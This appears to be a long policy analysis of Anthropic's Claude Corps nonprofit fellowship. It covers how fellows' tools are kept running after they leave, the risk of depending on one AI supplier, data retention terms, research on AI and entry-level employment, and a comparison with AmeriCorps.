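Like Claude Corps, several older programs have lent people to organizations for a limited time. AmeriCorps VISTA members spend a year strengthening groups that fight poverty. Google.org lends Google employees to nonprofits, and Code for America, now a Claude Corps host itself, used to place technologists in city governments. To learn whether such help lasts, someone has to check what is still in use a year or two later, since counts of people placed or projects finished don't measure this.

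The Environmental Defense Fund (EDF) runs Climate Corps, which places fellows in organizations to work on energy and climate projects. According to EDF's *FAQ*, hosts can decide whether to act on a fellow's recommendations, but they are supposed to send updates after the fellowship ends. Anthropic's list of duties for Claude Corps hosts includes monthly surveys during the year and nothing comparable afterward, though the agreements that hosts sign may require some later reporting.

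Recommendations also stay useful without upkeep for longer than software does. A report on how to cut a building's energy use may still be right after two years, but an intake screener that nobody has maintained could be giving wrong answers by then.

The Stanford class is a small example of a handover. At the end of the first quarter, each team packaged its prototype, a memo on how it had developed the tool, its quality standards and its test data. Newcomers replaced some of the students for the second quarter. The package let them see what the tool was supposed to do and check whether their changes had made it worse. A fellow could leave the same package for a host, but will often be handing the work to someone who already has a full-time job and less time to continue it than the students had.

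Some tools last because more than one organization has a stake in them. The Oregon State Bar and the Virginia Legal Aid Society both connect their own systems to FETCH, a shared classifier, and both helped fund the research. A legal aid clinic with a fellow might do better to connect to a classifier like FETCH than to build its own, because it would have less code to maintain, although the fellow's portfolio would be less impressive.

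Moving from a pilot to regular use is slow even for organizations with their own AI projects. In *From Pilot to Practice* (Ayala, 2026), Lone Star Legal Aid describes spending the spring and summer of 2026 on three chatbots and on the infrastructure, partnerships and safeguards needed to keep them in use. A host would have to do much of the same work during a fellow's second six months, when new projects are likely to be most tempting.

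### What it costs to keep going

Hosts can plan for the cost of supervision because it ends with the fellowship, but the cost of maintaining AI tools continues. If a staff member spent four hours a week checking transcripts, updating rules and answering colleagues' questions, at $45 an hour for pay and benefits, the host would spend about $9,400 a year, nearly as much as the one-time $10,000 grant. The four hours are only an illustration. A simple tracker might need a few hours a year, while a screener that handles people in danger could need far more than four hours a week.

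Keeping the fellow would solve most of these problems, but the host would need roughly $106,000 a year. Most nonprofits spend less than 3 percent of their budgets on technology, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *5 Key Findings From Our Nonprofit Technology Survey*. At 3 percent, an organization that spends $3.5 million a year would use its entire technology budget on that one salary.

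Hosts can't count on other donors to pay for their use of AI. In the Center for Effective Philanthropy's survey of 215 foundations, about 90 percent of those that answered gave their grantees no support for using AI. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Nonprofits Are Embracing AI, but Many Struggle to Find Funding* reports that 84 percent of nonprofits that build their work around AI named funding for systems, tools and talent as their greatest need, and nearly half said that AI had raised their expenses.

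Upkeep may become easier as AI improves. By 2028, a paralegal might be able to ask Claude to update an income limit or repair a broken connection without a programmer's help. The paralegal would still have to check that the change hadn't broken something else, so a good set of test cases could be worth more than the code. With 200 real requests and the correct answer to each, the clinic could test a repaired or completely new screener in an afternoon.

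Written policies and procedures are easier to maintain than software. A one-page policy on what client information staff may enter into Claude needs only an occasional review, as does a procedure for drafting a grant report that includes which facts a person must check. New employees can follow both without having met the fellow. In the NTEN and Bridgespan survey, 62 percent of those who answered the relevant question said clear guidelines would help them use AI more confidently and responsibly.

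Nonprofits can learn some of this without a fellow. Anthropic and GivingTuesday, which promotes charitable giving, offer a free AI course for nonprofit staff with no technical background. But a comment by Nayid Orozco, who manages Mercy Corps's use of Claude, gives some support to Ellison's case for sending people. Orozco said the difference between people who love the tool and people who give up on it is almost always whether someone showed them how to use it well. The comment comes from a customer story, but it fits the survey finding that time to learn is scarcer than money for the tools.

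A nonprofit with five staff and nobody to check transcripts should therefore be careful about asking for an AI screener. It would probably gain more from clear procedures, a few well-trained colleagues and a working spreadsheet. A larger legal aid group with a technology manager could reasonably take on the screener, provided the manager helps test it long before the fellow's last week.

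## Whether the program ties nonprofits to one supplier

The published terms of Claude Corps don't require a nonprofit to keep using Claude after its fellow leaves. But The Next Web argued at the launch that a host would build its daily work around Anthropic's product and then find it hard to stop using it. How hard it is to stop depends mostly on how the fellow builds the tools.

### What pulls a host toward Claude

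A nonprofit must have a paid Team or Enterprise subscription under Claude for Nonprofits before it can apply, according to Anthropic's June 2026 answers for hosts. Some nonprofits that subscribe in order to apply won't get a fellow, so the program can bring Anthropic new subscribers even where it places no one.

It isn't certain that this rule covers Cohorts 2 and 3. The June answers apply it to hosts in general and add other conditions for the first cohort. But in the worksheet for the application form, Anthropic wrote only that "Cohort 1 hosts must be Claude for Nonprofits customers". By 22 November, Anthropic was telling applicants that their host would set up their Claude account, which suggests that the rule, or a similar one, still applies. A nonprofit applying for 2027 should assume that it does unless Anthropic says otherwise.

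The training also steers nonprofits toward Claude. Fellows take courses on Claude and Claude Code, and Anthropic describes their projects as helping hosts "use Claude across their missions". The host's staff get access to Anthropic's training too. The published outline doesn't mention other companies' models, so fellows will probably use Claude even when a cheaper model would work as well.

The $2,500 in credits matters less. Anthropic provides the credits for the fellow's work, so the host should expect to pay for its tools after the fellow leaves.

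### What leaves a host free

Hosts choose the projects, decide which records a fellow can see, and own everything their fellows build. Anthropic's published answers don't forbid a fellow from building a tool that also runs on a rival's model, but the agreements hosts sign after selection could add conditions.

If a clinic owns the code for an intake screener but the code sends every request to Claude, the clinic can't run the screener without Claude until someone changes the code. Ownership gives the clinic the right to make that change or to hire someone who can.

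Leaving is contractually simple, because Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* let a customer end the agreement at any time by giving notice. Anthropic must give 30 days' notice to end it without a specific cause, and it can change its published prices on 30 days' notice. It promises nonprofits that their discount will last as long as their nonprofit status does, but the discounted price can still rise if the published price does.

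### What a host pays and what its fellows cost

Nonprofits paid $8 per user a month for the Team plan and $10 for Enterprise as of June 2026, according to Anthropic's *Getting started with Claude for nonprofits*. Anthropic's regular list price is $20 a month for a standard Team seat with annual billing and $100 for a premium seat, which is for heavy users.

If a host has two fellows and puts all 50 of its staff on the Team plan, it pays Anthropic $4,800 a year. The fellows' share of Anthropic's $150 million is about $300,000, which covers $170,000 in salaries as well as benefits and training. The table compares that $300,000 with what Anthropic would collect from the same 50 people at different prices.

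| Plan for 50 staff | Price per user a month | Revenue a year | Years to reach $300,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team, nonprofit price | $8 | $4,800 | about 63 |
| Enterprise, nonprofit price | $10 | $6,000 | 50 |
| Team, ordinary price | $20 | $12,000 | 25 |
| Team premium seats, ordinary price | $100 | $60,000 | 5 |

The Enterprise figure may be too low. Ordinary Enterprise customers pay for usage on top of the seat fee, according to the software vendor Runbear, and usage of a busy tool could easily cost more than the seats. In other ways the table overstates Anthropic's gain, because it counts revenue instead of profit and includes hosts that were already paying for Claude. If all 400 hosts had 50 people on the Team plan at the nonprofit price, Anthropic would collect $1.92 million a year, which is too little to explain spending $150 million on the program.

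The calculation changes for a very large host, because no organization can have more than four fellows. A nonprofit with 5,000 people on Enterprise would pay $600,000 a year before usage, which is about what four fellows cost. A few of the early hosts are big enough for this to be conceivable, but most nonprofits are much smaller.

### What the sum leaves out

Subscriptions are probably the smallest part of what Anthropic stands to gain. Its standard terms let it publicly name customers and use their logos unless they opt out. Customers also agree to "consider in good faith" requests for joint marketing or a quote from an executive. A food bank's praise is worth far more than $4,800 to a company about to sell shares to the public. Daniela Amodei told Gamboa that being open about its values had served Anthropic well, because people who like those values "really like us".

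A rise of 0.02 percent in Anthropic's valuation would more than cover the program's cost. Nobody could detect a gain that small or trace it to Claude Corps, so the idea that the program could pay for itself this way is impossible to prove and hard to dismiss.

A thousand fellows will finish the program knowing Claude better than any other model, and some of them will go on to work at hospitals, state agencies and companies that buy far more AI than a nonprofit does. The program may also help Anthropic hire people who care about this sort of work. Anthropic also gains knowledge of the nonprofit sector, which Varela thinks nonprofits may be giving away for too little in return. Its standard terms let it use any feedback from customers without owing them anything.

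None of these gains has a published dollar value, so the sum shows little about whether the program will pay for itself in other ways. It does count against the cruder version of the charge, that Anthropic is buying subscriptions from nonprofits.

### What it takes to move to another model

Varela's warning about dependence draws on nonprofits' experience with donor databases, which are hard to leave largely because they hold the donor records. Claude usually leaves those records in the database and reads them through a connector, a piece of software that links the two. Replacing Claude should therefore be easier than replacing the database, though it would still take some work.

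Prompts are plain text that anyone can copy in minutes, but another model may respond to the same words differently. If a fellow has spent weeks adjusting a prompt until Claude stops missing urgent cases, the host has to test the prompt again before relying on a rival model to catch them too.

Nonprofits can often move their connectors to a new supplier as well. Many of Claude's connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking AI models to other software, and Anthropic's connectors for the nonprofit services Blackbaud, Candid and Benevity are open-source. Idealist Consulting's *Claude for nonprofits* describes custom MCP connectors as a way to extend Claude without "locking into a one-size-fits-all solution". Idealist is an Anthropic partner with services to sell, but its point about lock-in holds if the new supplier also supports MCP.

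Tools built on services that Anthropic hosts are harder to move to another supplier, because they need new code to run there. One such service is Claude Managed Agents, where Anthropic normally stores the record of each session until the customer deletes it.

| Part of the work | What the host can take with it | What it has to redo |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | The text | Testing, and often some rewording |
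| Test cases with correct answers | All of them | Nothing |
| MCP connectors | Most of the software | Permissions and testing |
| Services that Anthropic runs | Instructions and exported data | The code that depends on them |
| Staff habits | General skills, such as checking an answer | A feel for where the new model goes wrong |

The time staff need to adjust could be the largest cost of switching. If each of 50 employees needed four hours (a guess) to get used to a different product, at $45 an hour, the switch would cost $9,000, nearly two years of Claude subscriptions at the nonprofit price. Claude's nonprofit discount also discourages switching. Early in 2026, VICE put OpenAI's nonprofit price for ChatGPT Business at $20 per user a month with annual billing, so subscriptions for the same 50 people would cost $12,000 a year instead of $4,800. Larger nonprofits may get a lower price, since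 by July Goodstack, which checks nonprofit status, listed discounts of up to 75 percent on ChatGPT Enterprise.

A fellow can limit the technical work of switching suppliers by keeping the code that calls Claude in one place, where a later programmer can replace it, and by saving the prompts and test cases as ordinary files. FETCH, the legal classifier that Steenhuis tested, already combines models from three companies, so dropping one would not require rebuilding it. AI is also making this kind of rewriting easier. A host could quite possibly ask Claude to convert its tool to a competitor's model and get a usable first version the same day.

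### The suspension of two models in June

A US government order tested Anthropic customers' reliance on one supplier the day after the launch. The NonProfit Times reported that on 12 June the Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and the more powerful Claude Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own employees.

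Anthropic turned both models off for everybody "rather than attempting to segment access by nationality", as the law firm Greenberg Traurig put it in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Even American customers with no foreign staff lost access. Anthropic's other models kept working.

The government let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and *Fable's Return and Fallout* dates the return of Fable 5 on Anthropic's own platforms to 1 July. The interruption lasted 19 days for most Fable users. Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* that it was still working to restore access through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so a customer who had bought the model through one of those cloud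 services as a precaution would have waited longer than one who bought it directly.

Fable 5 also came back on new terms. Team subscribers could use up to half of their weekly allowance on it through 7 July, and after that they had to use credits. A nonprofit that had budgeted for a flat monthly fee could have had to pay extra for the model it relied on.

No Claude Corps host had a fellow's tool disrupted, because the first fellows weren't due to start until October. But if a legal aid group that takes 18,000 calls a year had been using such a tool to send every call through Fable 5, about 940 calls would have come in during those 19 days. The group might have lost an hour if the fellow had made the model easy to change and had already tested another Claude model. If the fellow had left and nobody knew where the setting was, staff would have had to go back to answering every call themselves,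 provided they still remembered the old process.

Switching to another Claude model was enough this time, but if an order covered all of a company's models, only a second supplier would help. The government could issue such an order against any American AI company, so moving from Anthropic to OpenAI wouldn't remove the risk.

If a supplier enforced an order by restricting access according to nationality, the effect on some nonprofits might be worse than a complete shutdown. Greenberg Traurig warns that companies may have to control access to internal tools that include a restricted model, because foreign employees and contractors could use the model indirectly through them. A refugee organization with staff from thirty countries, for example, would have to work out who was allowed to use its own software.

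Hosts can't expect compensation for any of this. Under the commercial terms, Anthropic may suspend service when the law prohibits providing it, and accepts no liability for the resulting losses. For most other claims, its liability is capped at the fees the customer paid in the previous twelve months, which is $4,800 for the host with 50 staff.

### What happens to clients' records

Varela asks what AI companies may do with the records that nonprofits give them. Under Anthropic's commercial terms, which cover the Team and Enterprise plans and the API, Anthropic "may not train models on Customer Content". The customer keeps its rights to its inputs and owns the outputs.

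Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* describe one exception, the Development Partner Program, in which a customer turns on a setting that lets Anthropic use the customer's data, including for training. It's voluntary, but a host should decide in advance who may change that setting, and it probably shouldn't be the fellow.

Anthropic can promise not to train on data and still store it. For its most capable models, which it calls Covered Models, Anthropic keeps inputs and outputs for 30 days and may review them for safety. These models include Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *API and data retention*. By default, Anthropic doesn't keep conversations sent to other models through the API, though some features store data. A shelter for abuse survivors might reasonably choose a less capable model to avoid the 30-day retention.

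Chats in the Claude app follow the organization's retention settings. Records of Claude Code sessions, which Enterprise administrators can review through a compliance tool, stay on file for six years unless the organization sets a shorter period. A fellow who pastes real case files into Claude Code to find a bug could leave copies that remain for five years after the fellowship ends.

Under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, a clinic must have a contract called a business associate agreement with any outside company that handles patient information for it. Anthropic offers one for Enterprise and the API but not for the Team plan, which also lacks audit logs and custom retention controls. For a health clinic with 50 staff, Enterprise is worth the extra cost, which at nonprofit prices is $1,200 a year more than Team, plus any usage charges.

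Even with an Enterprise plan, the account's owner has to turn on the HIPAA setting and accept the agreement. The agreement doesn't cover data that Claude sends to other companies through connectors, and it covers Claude Code only after a further configuration step or under a separate arrangement in which Anthropic keeps no data. So a fellow at a clinic could finish the training, connect Claude to the clinic's Google Drive, and put patient records outside the agreement.

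Many hosts hold sensitive records that HIPAA doesn't cover. A legal aid lawyer has a duty of confidentiality to clients, and a housing charity's list of people who have asked for help can endanger someone hiding from a violent partner. The safest course is for fellows to build with invented or anonymized records and use real ones only for final testing. That also protects clients when a fellow shows a broken tool to a CodePath mentor or an Anthropic engineer, neither of whom works for the host.

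### How other companies' gifts compare

Claude Corps mostly provides nonprofits with workers and gives them little cash. The $50 million from OpenAI's foundation is for its People-First AI Fund, which supports nonprofits and other public service organizations that use AI. Varela, writing in Stanford Social Innovation Review, says the accelerators run by Google.org and Salesforce combine months of training, free access to experts, and funding.

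Varela doesn't say whether any of the three requires a particular product, which is the first thing a nonprofit worried about dependence would want to know. Cash with no conditions ties the recipient least. With $85,000, a nonprofit could hire its own technologist to compare suppliers, but it would have to find, train and supervise that person, perhaps without knowing the field well enough to judge their work. CodePath does much of this for Claude Corps hosts. Free experts from Google or Salesforce presumably also know their own employer's tools best, so the accelerators could steer a nonprofit toward one supplier as much as a fellow could, even without a formal requirement.

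The nonprofit sector still has little guidance of its own on such gifts. Independent Sector's panel is to develop an ethical framework for how nonprofits adopt AI, but it may not cover the terms of donations. NTEN offers sample policies as a starting point for an organization's rules on using AI, through a resource hub it built with the National Council of Nonprofits and Maryland Nonprofits.

Anthropic fills part of the gap with *Claude for nonprofits*, a training page that includes a 25-minute tutorial on data handling and AI policies, as well as an example in which a fundraiser checks the rules before putting a donor list into Claude. This training is useful, but a supplier has little reason to teach its customers how to switch to a competitor.

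A host can test how dependent it has become on Claude. About three months before the fellowship ends, it could ask the fellow to run the tool's test cases on another company's model and write down what breaks. If the other model gets nearly everything right, the host can treat Claude as replaceable. If it fails badly, or nobody can work out how to connect it, the fellow still has time to fix the problem.

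## Whether a company's fellowship can answer job losses from AI

Claude Corps offers 1,000 one-year jobs. How much that helps depends on how many jobs AI is eliminating, which economists still disagree about. Most of the evidence of harm so far concerns young people looking for their first office jobs, the group the fellowship is meant for.

### What has happened to entry-level jobs

The best-known evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for American employers. The study follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million workers in any month, and ranks occupations by how easily a language model could take over their tasks. Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11 percent in the two most exposed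 fifths of occupations and grew about 10 percent in the rest. Employment in the exposed group is therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. A year earlier the gap was 15 percent.

Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Firms mostly hired fewer young people instead of dismissing more of them, and young people's employment fell mainly in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, not to help with them. The researchers drew that distinction from Anthropic's records of how people use Claude. They found no sign of widespread job losses. Total employment in their sample grew about 6 percent, and employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI grew about 4 percent.

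*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports findings from the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the job market, and RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps workers adapt to AI. They found about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than the 33.4 million predicted by the trend from 2005 to 2019. That gap includes jobs that were never created. The number of white-collar jobs has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million. The researchers caution that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap.

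Government survey data are less alarming. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official unemployment rate. They compared graduates aged 22 to 25 in June, July and August 2026, when the newest graduates are looking for work, with graduates in the previous four summers. Unemployment didn't jump, and it didn't rise significantly compared with older graduates or with young people who hadn't been to college. Including graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively searching raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but there was still no significant increase in 2026.

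The Budget Lab at Yale, in results published by Brookings, also found little change, with the mix of occupations broadly stable over the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. A 2026 study from the University of Maryland's Robert H. Smith School of Business found that demand for new graduates had strengthened. But *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) describes work by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, who found that firms adopting AI slowed their hiring of juniors, so junior employment fell relative to senior employment.

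Some of these results are compatible, because AI could be closing off some first jobs without leaving many more graduates out of work. For example, a graduate who wanted to be a programmer and now manages a café counts as employed in the household survey, but the payroll data show one fewer young person in an occupation exposed to AI.

It is harder to tell how much of the fall AI caused. *What is really happening to jobs*, a review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), points out that the Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. Two studies found that hiring in occupations exposed to AI began to fall between those dates. Remote work may also matter, since beginners learn less when their colleagues are at home. When Brynjolfsson and his co-authors controlled for such factors, the entry-level declines became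 notable only from 2024, when AI was better and more companies used it.

Google economists were among those who blamed interest rates for the gap. It has kept widening long after rates peaked, which counts against that explanation, and Brynjolfsson told Fortune (2026), "Whatever it is, it's not going away." But he and his colleagues also report that the gap shrinks when they account for education, that some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and that it is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. They don't present it as an estimate of what AI caused. AI is probably holding back some entry-level hiring now, though nobody has a reliable figure for how much.

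### A thousand places

There is one Claude Corps place for every 1,500 missing jobs in the Burning Glass estimate. The comparison is rough because the estimate covers workers of all ages and AI may explain only some of the missing jobs. But even if AI accounted for a tenth of them, there would be 150 for each fellow.

The $150 million is also very small compared with Anthropic's $965 billion valuation in June. A valuation isn't cash, but the company could afford a bigger program.

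No company could close a gap of this size with fellowships. Giving 1.5 million people a year in Claude Corps, at $150,000 each, would cost $225 billion. That is nearly a quarter of what investors thought Anthropic was worth, and the company would have to spend it again the next year.

The fellowship can still be a good pilot. If Claude Corps fails, it's much better to learn that from 1,000 people than after spending billions on 100,000. A small trial can also detect a benefit, as the Year Up trial did when it found a large, lasting gain in earnings with only 2,544 participants.

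But a successful pilot is useful only if somebody can afford to expand it. At the present rate, 10,000 fellows would cost $1.5 billion, more than the annual budget of AmeriCorps. A government would probably have to lower the salary or shorten the training, which would make it a different program from the one Anthropic tested. The results could also get worse as the program grows. A thousand former fellows might find jobs easily because few applicants have their experience, but 100,000 would be competing with one another.

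The idea does suit the problem the Stanford researchers describe. They found that employment fell for young people in occupations built on written, standardized knowledge, which AI reproduces well. Employment rose for experienced workers in occupations that depend on knowledge gained through practice. Beginners can't gain that practical knowledge without a first job, which Claude Corps provides.

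Fellows could also eliminate entry-level jobs at their hosts. Suppose a fellow builds an intake tool and the nonprofit then doesn't replace a junior intake worker who leaves. If that happened once at each of 400 hosts, the program would have created 1,000 one-year jobs and eliminated 400 continuing ones. Most hosts have more demand than they can meet, so they may well use the saved hours to help more people. Anthropic could ask them to commit to that before the fellow arrives. It already advises businesses to decide in advance how they will use the time that AI frees up, "rather than defaulting to headcount reductions".

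### What Anthropic proposes for displaced workers

That advice comes from the *Economic Policy Framework* (2026), which Anthropic published in June alongside the fellowship. The framework is mostly about what the US government should do, and ties the response to the unemployment rate.

| Unemployment | Main proposals for workers |
|---|---|
| About 5% | Investment accounts for every American; temporary top-ups for people who take a lower-paid job after losing one; training grants; tax credits for companies that move workers into new roles instead of cutting them |
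| About 10% | Longer unemployment benefits that start automatically; help for the hardest-hit industries; monthly payments for people whose benefits have run out or who can't find a first job |
| Above historical peaks | Long-term income support; more publicly funded work in communities; possibly a universal basic income, with new taxes to pay for it |

At every level of unemployment, Anthropic wants better statistics on AI and jobs, including compulsory reports from AI companies such as itself. It also wants a small government unit to watch for early signs of trouble, and it wants states to modernize their unemployment insurance systems, many of which could not handle the number of claims during the pandemic. At 10 percent unemployment, Anthropic would support rules that slow the pace at which companies replace workers, if they applied to every company. It argues that a company that slowed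 down alone would lose its market to the others.

The unemployment rate is a poor signal of the harm that has shown up so far. If companies stop hiring beginners and those beginners take other work, the rate barely moves. Yet the monthly payments for people who can't find a first job wouldn't start until unemployment had roughly doubled. Anthropic also wants governments to watch wages, underemployment and the share of people in the labor force, but it doesn't say what levels of these should trigger action.

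The framework is also least definite about the measures likely to cost AI companies most. For the worst case, it lists possible taxes on AI use, measured by tokens, computing power or revenue, and higher taxes on capital gains, but Anthropic writes that it is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies". The company says it will pay its "fair share" but doesn't suggest an amount. An earlier step could use equity in AI companies to help fund the investment accounts, which would give the public something like the stake that Varela wants for nonprofits.

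In an essay that Newsday reported on in June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax could pay for a basic income if AI permanently reduced the demand for labor.

Anthropic says on *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the web page that introduced the framework, that it is willing to help fund the responses it recommends. It counts the fellowship and the separate $200 million as two parts of a $350 million commitment. The $200 million pays for research, through an Economic Futures Research Fund, on what would help people who have lost their jobs, and doesn't go directly to them.

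Anthropic's *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026), published on 22 July, gives the details. Universities, research institutes and experienced nonprofits can apply, mostly for grants of $5 million to $30 million, so the money will cover between seven and 40 projects of that size. A displaced worker would benefit only by taking part in one of the trials, or later, if a government acted on the findings.

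Several of the projects Anthropic wants to fund are directly relevant to the fellowship. Some would test apprenticeships and mentoring for beginners whose routine tasks AI has taken over. Others would pay people to work in schools, libraries, parks and community health, and measure the effects on employment and well-being. Anthropic also suggests a "fire drill", in which a state rapidly expands a proven training program to see whether it still works at that speed. These experiments could produce better evidence for public policy than Claude Corps because researchers would design them from the start to compare different approaches.

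The July agenda opened the grant competition but didn't name any winners. Anthropic has also become one of the main corporate partners of RAISE US, along with Amazon, Microsoft and others. *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026) reported that RAISE US was starting with more than $500 million to spend on training and job programs, first in Arkansas, Connecticut, Maryland and Utah. In September, Anthropic outlined how the US job market might change under three levels of disruption (Jassem, 2026, *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs*). Since June, Anthropic has produced plans, forecasts and a call for proposals. This is reasonable progress for a research fund, but it hasn't yet helped many workers.

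### The comparison with AmeriCorps

AmeriCorps is the closest public equivalent to Claude Corps in the United States, and it is far larger. The AmeriCorps figures in the table are from just before the 2025 cuts, as reported in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *AmeriCorps Cuts Threaten Service Programs and Their Unifying Power, Advocates Warn* (2025).

| | AmeriCorps | Claude Corps |
|---|---|---|
| People | About 200,000 | 1,000 across three cohorts |
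| Money | About $1 billion a year in federal funds | An initial $150 million |
| Pay | A modest allowance; in the residential program, also health insurance and $7,000 for education | $85,000 and benefits |
| Typical work | Tutoring, disaster relief, conservation, support for veterans | Building AI tools and training staff |
| Who is in charge | A federal agency that Congress created and funds | Anthropic, with CodePath and Social Finance |

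AmeriCorps's federal budget works out to about $5,000 a person, compared with $150,000 for Claude Corps. The real difference in cost is smaller, because the federal government pays only part of what AmeriCorps members receive. Even so, Anthropic spends enough on each fellow to attract people who couldn't live on an AmeriCorps allowance, and a government would need $30 billion to do the same for 200,000 people.

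Maryland's state service program falls between the two. A full-time member who finishes the program on its lowest wage would earn about $31,000, so one Claude Corps fellow's salary would pay for nearly three such members.

AmeriCorps had support from both parties for most of its history, but that didn't protect it from cuts. In April 2025, staff from the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, arrived at its headquarters and ended 1,000 programs and the work of more than 32,000 members and senior volunteers. On 15 April, about 750 people in the residential program learned that they had to leave immediately, with months of service left. One crew had just finished repairing affordable housing in Portland, Oregon, when the agency sent its members home.

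The White House cited eight years of failed audits. Letters to organizations that lost grants said their work no longer fitted the agency's priorities, but the agency hadn't announced new ones. By early May 2025, about 115 of its 500 career staff remained, more than 20 states had sued, and the president's budget proposed closing the agency. A year later, Gamboa still described AmeriCorps as "gutted".

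That was the background to Ellison's remark that he had long been thinking about redesigning AmeriCorps for AI. He wanted to reach governments and schools, where AmeriCorps already places people, as well as nonprofits. With Claude Corps he has built something narrower in this respect, because hosts must have 501(c)(3) status, which excludes ordinary government agencies and public schools.

### Does the program hold back public action?

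DeVaan objects that the public should decide what AI companies owe. A company's program could interfere with that by replacing public help or giving politicians an excuse to delay it. But it could also work out the details of a program that a government later takes over.

There is little sign that the fellowship is replacing AmeriCorps. The AmeriCorps cuts came more than a year before Anthropic announced the fellowship, so it can't have caused them, and its 1,000 places don't make up for the more than 32,000 lost. Private money has filled a few of the gaps. The Refill Jackson Initiative, a job-training nonprofit in Mississippi with nine AmeriCorps members, turned to foundations and companies to keep them employed. Its director said their health insurance and education money were harder to replace. DeVaan has reason to fear roughly this outcome, in which help that people once had by law now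 depends on which donors their employer can find.

A more serious worry is that the company's spending could delay government action. A senator reluctant to tax AI companies can point to the $350 million and say the industry is already acting. The research fund could also become a reason to wait, because large trials are slow. The best results from Year Up took seven years. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* argues that uncertainty about AI's effects is no excuse for failing to help workers today. In July, sixteen Nobel laureates joined "We Must Act Now", a call to prepare for AI's economic effects published by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab.

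But Anthropic wants governments to act now on the statistics, the investment accounts and the better unemployment systems, and it has asked researchers to publish early findings. It also says that only governments can "comprehensively support workers" through the transition, which is close to DeVaan's own position. The real test will come when a legislature proposes a tax or a rule that would cost Anthropic a lot of money. The charge of delay will look weak if the company backs the bill, but DeVaan will have been right if it lobbies against the bill and cites Claude Corps as an alternative.

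The federal government may not do much in either case. Gina Raimondo, the former commerce secretary who co-founded RAISE US, has "almost no confidence" that it will deal with the disruption, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Says Federal Government Unlikely To Respond Effectively* (2026). RAISE US works mainly with states and employers for now. The more such groups take on, the easier federal inaction may be to accept, although RAISE US's funding doesn't explain that inaction.

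The history of AmeriCorps is the best reason to think a private program could prepare the way for a public one. In the 1980s, nonprofits such as City Year and Teach For America were finding ways to involve young people in service, and several states were experimenting too. In 1990, President George H. W. Bush signed a law that funded demonstration programs. Senator Edward Kennedy and his staff drew on ideas from both parties for the larger program, AmeriCorps, which President Bill Clinton signed into law in 1993. The Chronicle of Philanthropy quotes Catherine Milton, who helped set up AmeriCorps, as saying that they could do things on a small scale but federal money would help them do more.

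Claude Corps could play a similar part. Anthropic hopes that others, public or private, will build on it toward "a large-scale nationwide effort". A state could use its matching process, training materials and lessons from failed placements to avoid a year or two of mistakes. But City Year had allies in Congress who wanted to expand national service, while Anthropic launched its fellowship after an administration had tried to abolish national service. Unless the politics change, states are more likely than the federal government to build on the program.

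### What public control would change

A public program could choose its hosts by need. Anthropic, at least for the first cohort, looks for enthusiasm and a Claude subscription, which favors nonprofits that already like AI. A state might start with the counties where young people have the most trouble finding work, or send fellows to public schools and benefits offices. It might also accept 45-year-olds who have lost office jobs, whereas Anthropic seeks people early in their careers.

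A public corps might not make AI the main purpose of its work. Irwin and Brown report that Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to three Democratic presidents, wants governments to use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services. He would rather keep everyone employed than pay people for the jobs they've lost. Anthropic's framework includes a similar idea, but mainly for the most severe level of disruption. A corps based on Sperling's proposal might hire far more classroom aides than people to build dashboards.

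Public control would probably change the tools as well. A state could invite several AI companies to compete, or give each host a budget and let it choose. It could require every tool to run on at least two companies' models, which would ease much of the worry about depending on one company. But fellows would need broader training, and they might lose the direct access to a supplier's engineers that makes Claude Corps attractive. A state could also pick the cheapest supplier for everyone, leaving hosts with less choice than they have now.

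The public would gain rights it doesn't have over Anthropic. It could see the budget, question the people in charge and vote out the politicians who appointed them. When the administration cut AmeriCorps, states could go to court, arguing in part that Congress had approved the money. If Anthropic decides against a fourth cohort, a nonprofit hoping to join it will have no such claim.

But elections can also end a program. The AmeriCorps members who had to leave in April 2025 might well have been safer with a private employer and a twelve-month contract. A good public version would need protection against sudden cuts, such as having the full year's pay set aside before anyone starts.

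Anthropic could give up some control without a new law. It could keep paying for the fellowship but let a board of nonprofits, workers and state officials choose the hosts, and let those hosts choose their AI supplier. That would answer a good part of DeVaan's complaint, since people outside the company would decide who gets help and what the program is for. Anthropic would still decide how much to give, and only a tax or another legal obligation would change that.

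## How the program's results could be measured

In its launch post, Anthropic committed to "rigorously measuring" how far hosts advance their missions and how fellows develop their skills and career prospects. Daniela Amodei told Gamboa that a review after the first year would help decide whether to continue and expand the program. Ellison says CodePath will publish what it learns from each cohort, including how best to measure AI fluency.

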